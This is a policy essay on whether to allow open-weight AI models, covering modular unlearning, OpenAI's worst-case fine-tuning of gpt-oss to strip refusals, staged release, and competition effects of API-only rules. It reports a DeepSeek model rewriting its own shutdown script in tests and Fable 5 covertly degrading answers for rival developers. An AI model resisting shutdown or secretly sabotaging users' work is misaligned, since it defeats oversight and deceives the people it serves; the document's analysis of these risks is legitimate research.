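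Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the model. The output of the enlarged part of a layer is

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + m₂ · module₂(x) + …

where x is the input and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. When the model reads a virology paper in training, the core and the virology module both help to predict the text. The training program always adjusts the module, but in the main experiment it adjusted the core only half the time. Most of what is specific to virology therefore ends up in the module. The developer could host the complete model for approved laboratories and publish a file from which it had deleted the module.

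Roland and colleagues scored the resulting model by how much of an ordinary model's training it takes to predict the same text equally well. A score of 1 means the model matches the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it matches that model 60% of the way through training. A lower score is better on a subject the developer wants to remove.

In a model with 800 million weights, deleting GRAM's modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language worked about as well as filtering those subjects out of the training text. When half the text had no subject labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85 (lower is better). Filtering let the whole model train on the unlabelled sensitive text, whereas GRAM's relevant module seems to have absorbed much of it. This advantage is useful because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

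GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, but Roland and colleagues tested it against a much weaker attack than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. They retrained their models on about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in that paper, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. They measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test whether anyone could use them to do harm. It is also unknown whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

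Larger models without the module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size, but Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. Anthropic had not used the method in any production model when the results came out in July 2026, but its chief executive cited modular training that month as a possible way to make open weights safer.

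### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can also accept that someone will remove the safeguards and measure how dangerous the model is without them. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers a skilled attacker who could spend at least $1 million on computing power but could not build such a model from scratch. The researchers trained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further to be as good as possible at biology and hacking.

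For biology, OpenAI gave the model a web browser and specialised training data. This modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on every internal test except one, where it led by one point. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The version OpenAI planned to publish was less of a step forward, since another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests.

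Training on 264 hacking challenges barely helped, and the retrained model still performed below o3. Neither model could complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in hacking or biology. In biology, "High" means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat.

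OpenAI retrained only its own model. DeepSeek's and the other open models might also have improved with retraining, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was available. But an attacker with better data or tools might have made gpt-oss more capable than OpenAI did. Wallace and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. They found mentions of removing unsafe training data for six families, a test of deliberate tampering only for gpt-oss, and tamper-resistant training for none. Some companies may have taken these measures without writing about them.

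### Testing in 2026

The British and American governments' testing bodies examined Kimi K3 while Moonshot was still hosting it. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, and Moonshot published the weights four days later, according to Forkast.

K3 scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, against 24% for GLM-5.2, then the best open model at hacking. It did not gain full control of a target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. In the 32-step simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

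K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, so an attacker would gain little by removing them. Publishing the weights still ended Moonshot's ability to monitor users and close their accounts. The assessment covered only hacking and reported no results for a retrained version.

DeepSeek has since adopted a stricter procedure on paper. Its policy of 3 December 2026 requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model, which shows what publication would add, and with leading closed models. The comparison with closed models could mislead, because a closed model with the same abilities comes with filters and logs that a downloaded one lacks. DeepSeek will also judge its own models, and it has a commercial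 interest in releasing them.

### Hosting first, publishing later

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights if it approves hosting and weight release separately. It hosts the model, watches how people use it, and releases the weights only if it finds little harm or if comparable models are already public. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) also recommends staged releases, to give defenders and safety researchers time to prepare. Hosting the model first helps the developer answer some questions much better than others.

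| Question | What the hosted period can show |
|---|---|
| Does the model have faults that testers missed? | A lot, because many people use it for ordinary work |
| What kinds of harm do people attempt? | Something, but only about people willing to use a monitored service |
| Do the refusals withstand clever prompts? | A lot, though the answer matters less once people can retrain the model |
| What could the model do after retraining? | Nothing, unless the developer or an outside tester retrains it |
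| Will new tools make it more dangerous next year? | Nothing |

A clean record with the hosted model is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a million people use the hosted model, and the developer would catch half of those who tried to do something catastrophic. If it catches nobody, the true rate of such users could still be as high as 6 in a million, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of catching none. If 3 million people then downloaded the weights, 18 of them could be such users. The real number might be higher, since anyone planning a serious crime has a reason to wait for the download.

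Casper and colleagues suggest letting users fine-tune the model on any data during the hosted period, so that the developer can see what people would do with the weights. This would give more realistic evidence, but the developer would have to be ready to withdraw dangerous versions quickly.

Waiting to publish weights until a comparable model is public relies less on catching criminals. It also keeps most of the benefit of a national ban, since most of that benefit would end once a comparable model was public anyway. The two models have to be comparable in the dangerous skill itself, after both have been retrained. Otherwise a developer could justify publishing by citing a rival model that is equally good at mathematics but much worse at hacking.

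A developer could also publish most of a model's layers and permanently keep the rest on its own server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, and the user's computer would have to contact the server for every token. Another method encrypts the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has prepared. Casper and colleagues say this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

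### Which risks these measures could cover

In biology, a worst-case test could already replace a ban on publishing weights. A model would pass if, even after retraining, it gave no more help than models already public and stayed below a fixed danger level. Filtering the training data or confining dangerous knowledge to removable modules may eventually allow stronger models to be published too, because that knowledge is specialised and comes from a small part of the training data. Nobody has yet shown that either method works in a frontier model against an attacker who both retrains it and supplies the missing papers. Until someone does, a regulator has good reason to keep the weights of any model that fails the test private, since a pandemic could do irreversible damage.

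Filtering is less promising for hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack. Delayed publication suits this risk better, because defenders can use the hosted model to repair software before attackers get an unmonitored copy. A delay that ends when a comparable open model appears could replace an indefinite ban now, provided that an outside body makes the comparison. Such a delay would still temporarily ban publishing the weights of a model well ahead of its open rivals.

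Loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, is the hardest case. ChinaTechNews describes a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Someone who downloads a model can leave these safeguards out. Filtering training data is also unlikely to help much, because resisting shutdown is a tendency rather than specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text from training data has not reliably made models behave better under attack.

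Tests before publication can identify models too weak to cause serious harm on their own, and there is no need to ban publishing those. None of these measures could yet replace a ban on publishing a model that can cause such harm and sometimes resists being switched off. But a ban would cover only part of the danger, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on OpenAI's own computers.

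## Would an API-only rule protect the leading AI companies from competition?

An API-only rule would give the leading American AI companies some protection, but not much as long as Chinese developers keep publishing the weights of strong models. The American companies with the best models already keep their weights private, so the rule would mainly restrict their American rivals that publish theirs. The protection would be much greater if the government also kept Chinese models off the market.

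### One seller or sixteen

Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. If the computing for a million tokens costs 20 cents, a host that charges $1 will lose customers to one that charges 25 cents. The developer of a closed model is under less pressure to cut its price, because nobody else can sell that model without the developer's permission.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) examines this difference on the aggregator OpenRouter. Sixteen companies hosted the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 there in 2025. Anthropic, Amazon and Google all offered Claude Sonnet 4 at identical prices, which suggests that Anthropic set them. The average price that summer, weighted by use, was $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones.

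Part of that gap reflects quality, because the closed models scored somewhat higher on average, and they may also have cost more to run. But some open models were both better and cheaper than closed ones. Alibaba's Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on a doctoral-level science test (75% to 67%) and a coding test (52% to 46%), and it cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1.

Open models also seem to push down the price of closed ones. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that closed rivals cut their prices after each major open release. Better chips and software were also lowering costs, so the cuts can't all be attributed to open models. The paper also found that the market for AI services became less concentrated. Its Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage market share, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A market split equally between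 two companies scores 5,000, and one split equally among five scores 2,000.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), by Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, gives prices for the strongest models of July 2026. The last column shows the cost of running each model through the same set of tests, which matters because some models use many more tokens than others.

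| Model | Weights | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open since late July | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3 was about as capable as Opus 4.8 and cost 35% less to test. Moonshot set K3's price while it was still the only company with the weights, so that 35% saving doesn't show what competing hosts would charge. Grok 4.5 shows that a closed model can also be cheap, although it was slightly weaker than K3.

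### Why customers still pay more

Despite the price gap, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025 and earned about 96% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue suggest that some companies have adapted their software to how one model behaves, others want a supplier they can hold liable, and others don't know that a cheaper model now performs as well. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that demand responds only weakly to price and that customers prefer closed models for their most valuable work.

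Open models have since gained a much larger share of use. According to Taboga, the share of OpenRouter's tokens processed by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. The number of tokens these models processed still nearly tripled, because total use grew almost eightfold. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

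Open models' share of tokens exaggerates the threat to closed companies' income. The venture investor Tunguz counted 69.1% of tokens going to open models in mid-2026. If closed models still cost eight times as much per token, as they did in summer 2025, the remaining 30.9% would bring in about 78% of the revenue. Open models also do more of the long programming jobs that use many tokens. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI together had nearly half of OpenRouter's traffic by number of requests, according to *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026).

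OpenRouter's users are also a small and unusual sample. It handled just under 1% of the market in 2025, and its customers chose a service that makes it easy to switch models. Large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud company.

### What would users lose without open models?

Nagle and Yue estimated that users could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to open models. For each closed model on OpenRouter, they looked for an open one that was cheaper and scored higher in the same week, and calculated the saving if every customer had switched. The median saving was 70.6% of all spending. They applied it to an estimate of the whole market:

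0.706 × $35.1 billion ≈ $24.8 billion

With other estimates of the market's size and the saving, the result ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. All these figures are based on the assumption that customers care only about price and test scores. They leave out what a bank would lose by switching if it pays extra for reliability and a contract it can enforce.

The $24.8 billion that supporters of open models often cite measures savings that customers passed up, so a ban on open models would not cost them that much. Nagle and Yue also estimated that if open models had disappeared and their users had moved to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good, those users would have paid only $350 million to $1.23 billion more. The increase is this small because few people used open models in 2025 and some closed models were cheap.

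That second estimate is probably too low for a ban because it leaves the prices of closed models unchanged, even though their developers would have less competition. Closed models accounted for about 96% of the assumed $35.1 billion, or $33.6 billion. If losing their open rivals let developers raise prices by 10%, and customers bought the same amount, customers would pay another $3.4 billion. The second estimate also predates the rapid growth of open models in 2026.

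### Building on someone else's model

Many companies start from a published model instead of training their own. Specialist hosts such as Together AI sell access to these models, and other firms fine-tune them for a particular industry. Taboga cites an estimate that the computing alone for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, cost $170 million. Companies that built on Llama avoided that cost. Under an API-only rule, the hosts would need a licence from the developer, and firms that fine-tune would depend on whatever service the developer chose to offer.

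A company that builds on an API also depends on a supplier that may become its competitor. Shrivastava describes a case from Mozilla's report on open-source AI. One outside company's harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, beat an AI laboratory's own by almost 22 percentage points on a coding test. Within two months, the laboratory had tailored its harness to its newest model and overtaken the best outside one. Customers got a better product, but the outside company could not have tailored a closed model to its own harness in the same way.

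### Fable 5's limits on rival development

Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. Partly to enforce that rule, Anthropic made Fable 5 covertly degrade some answers when it launched in June 2026. The model's safety document, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the practice. The degradation applied to work on the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the customer's prompt, changing the model's internal activity or adding a small fine-tuned adapter.

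Anthropic's reason was that recent models can speed up AI development. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those percentages are a poor measure of the effect on competition, because very few organisations build frontier models.

Critics objected within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic still let itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable was doing worse when the firm used it for work on running models efficiently, so the limits may also have affected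 customers who were not building a rival.

Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make the limits visible. The restriction itself stayed (The Next Web, 2026). Visibility still matters, because a customer who knows that Fable's help is limited can use another model for the task, as long as a good alternative exists. If every strong model were available only through an API, and every developer had similar terms, a newcomer might have no legal way to get a strong model's help with restricted tasks. A published model can also come with a restrictive licence, but its developer can't secretly weaken the copies that others run.

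### Who pays for compliance?

Rules with fixed costs are hardest on small companies. Suppose testing, security and legal work cost $4 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company with $40 million and 0.01% for one with $40 billion.

A rule that only bans releasing model weights costs almost nothing to obey, since a developer just has to keep its files private. The expense would come from any added conditions, such as outside security reviews or customer monitoring. But the ban itself may take away a new developer's best way of becoming known, which is publishing its models. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimated that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers that publish are mostly counting on later gains. A large company with millions of subscribers can give up publishing more easily than a newcomer can.

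A threshold can exempt small developers from both the costs and the ban. In 2025, Anthropic suggested one for a set of transparency rules, which would have covered only developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital, according to PPC Land. However, a threshold doesn't help a small company that builds on a large developer's weights. If the rule stops Amazon from publishing its next Ergo model, a start-up that planned to fine-tune it loses that option even though the start-up is exempt.

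### Why the protection might be small

The leading closed companies already keep the weights of their best models private, without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Google also publish open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma, but these are not their best ones. An API-only rule would therefore leave their main products unchanged, but it could still protect them by restricting their competitors.

Computing capacity is another large barrier. A newcomer that can't afford to train or serve a frontier model won't become a serious rival just because the law lets it publish its weights. Even Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of launching Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing capacity. But open weights let companies divide the work. Moonshot paid to train the model, and other companies with spare chips could serve it once the weights were public.

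Taboga argues that open models mostly move profits from one part of the industry to another. Customers buy a whole service, including software, support and a contract, and a file of weights replaces only part of it. Market prices partly fit this view. In the two days around K3's launch, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell 35% and 17%, while futures tied to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI fell only 2% and 5%. Investors may have thought that K3 mainly threatened companies that sell similar models with few other services. But this is weak evidence, because other news also moved markets that week and few people trade those futures. If Taboga is right, banning open models would bring the large closed companies less new profit than their critics expect.

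### An American rule and Chinese models

A rule that bound only American developers would not restrict most of the strongest open competitors. Chinese companies made at least four of the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in June 2026. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* similarly argues, about safety, that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does to its own developers.

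A Chinese company can quickly take advantage of an American restriction, as Zhipu did when it launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 went offline. Zhipu cited the government's order as evidence that customers can't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The rise reflects investors' expectations rather than how many customers switched, and the new model itself probably contributed to it. The shares fell 35% a month later, when Moonshot launched K3, which suggests that other Chinese developers limit what any one of them can gain.

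The closed American companies would gain most from customers who can't or won't use Chinese models. Australia, for example, banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in 2025. For a defence contractor with a similar policy, American open-weight models are the main alternative to an American API. An API-only rule would remove the strongest of those open models and leave the contractor with a few closed suppliers.

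If the government restricted Chinese models as well, ordinary businesses would be in the same position. PPC Land, citing Axios, reports that officials considered several such measures, including putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist. One unnamed source said that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open models to the administration every few months. Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever advocated such a ban. He said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition, which had never been Anthropic's goal. But Anthropic wants the government to act against Chinese companies that copy American models. If that action kept their models out of the United States, Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competitors even without a general ban.

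### What each side sells

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who has advised the administration on AI, calls such rules regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, closed developers do stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. Opponents of such rules also have money at stake.

| Who | What they sell | Position in 2026 | How openness affects them |
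|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access to closed models | Opposes a general ban; wants safety tests, chip controls and action against copying | Cheap open models compete with its API |
| OpenAI | Access to closed models; also publishes gpt-oss | Signed the July letter for open weights; wants national rules and warns about copying | The same, though its own open models may attract customers |
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed | More companies run models and buy chips |
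| Microsoft, Amazon and Google | Cloud computing and their own models | Signed | They can charge for hosting open models, but hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic or both |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Investment in start-ups | Signed | Start-ups get cheaper models to build on |
| Zhipu and Moonshot | Services based on models they publish | Publish their weights | Customers abroad can adopt their models without trusting their servers |

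The July letter said that open weights strengthen competition among clouds and chipmakers as well as among model developers, and several of its signatories sell cloud services or chips. Bill Gurley, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, said Anthropic didn't sign because open weights compete with its business strategy. That may be true, but openness also suits the strategy of many who signed.

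Some of the research has ties to the industry as well. Nagle works for both MIT and the Linux Foundation, which signed the letter. Nagle disclosed in *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) that Meta had commissioned an earlier Linux Foundation project on the benefits of open models. The $35.1 billion market estimate is based on a survey by Menlo Ventures, an investor in OpenRouter. These ties are a reason to check the assumptions, and Nagle and Yue made that easier by publishing the much smaller figure for a world without open models.

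### Limiting the damage to competition

A regulator that wanted an API-only rule could reduce its side effects. It could base the threshold on what a model can do, so that developers could still publish large models that turned out to be harmless. It could also set an expiry date, because a rule that outlasts its safety benefit still stops American developers from competing.

The law could also require companies that sell access to give notice before changing their terms, tell customers when a model is set to give worse answers than it could, and offer competitors the same service as everyone else. The last duty needs an exception, because a right to use a model for any purpose would include a right to train a copy on its answers. The law could let a developer forbid customers to train on its model's answers in bulk, but not let it refuse a customer ordinary programming help because that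 customer also builds AI.

Making a developer license its model to several hosts would achieve little by itself, as the identical prices for Claude Sonnet 4 suggest. Even if the hosts could set their own prices, they would have to cover the developer's fee. With a fee of $1.50 per million tokens and computing costs of 20 cents, competition could not push the price below $1.70 for long. The regulator would also have to control the fee, which is difficult when nobody knows what a fair return on a frontier model is.

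Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing Chinese open models would be a "big problem for doing research". An exemption could let approved researchers receive weights, but it would not help a start-up that wanted to sell a product. The developer should not choose the researchers, since some would be studying its faults or working with its rivals.

### Trading antitrust relief for open releases

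*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 Manhattan Institute paper by Gupta, Fuller and Speer, proposes using antitrust protection to get American companies to publish more open-weight models. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and the leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour, or protection from liability, so that they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and copying. Under the proposal, companies would receive this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

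The schedule is meant to let businesses plan around American open models, which companies publish irregularly. A business that can't plan around the next release may choose Qwen or DeepSeek instead. Regular releases would also let many hosts compete on price. The proposal is compatible with a narrow non-release mandate, because a model that failed the evaluation would stay private.

The companies' willingness to accept would depend on how much they need the antitrust relief. The lawyer Evan Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives them more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. If Congress passed such a bill without asking for anything in return, the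 companies would have little reason to publish.

The relief could also harm competition if it were too broad. The companies have asked for an exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. A safe harbour limited to exchanging warnings about attacks and fraudulent accounts would be less risky than one that let competitors agree on when to launch products.

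The timing of the releases matters most. Epoch AI found that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. If American companies published each model a year after its launch, it would be about eight months behind the best open model, and few customers would have reason to choose it over a Chinese one. Publishing after four months would make the American models competitive, and similar models would usually be public by then. But the companies would give up much more income, so Congress would probably have to offer them more than antitrust relief.
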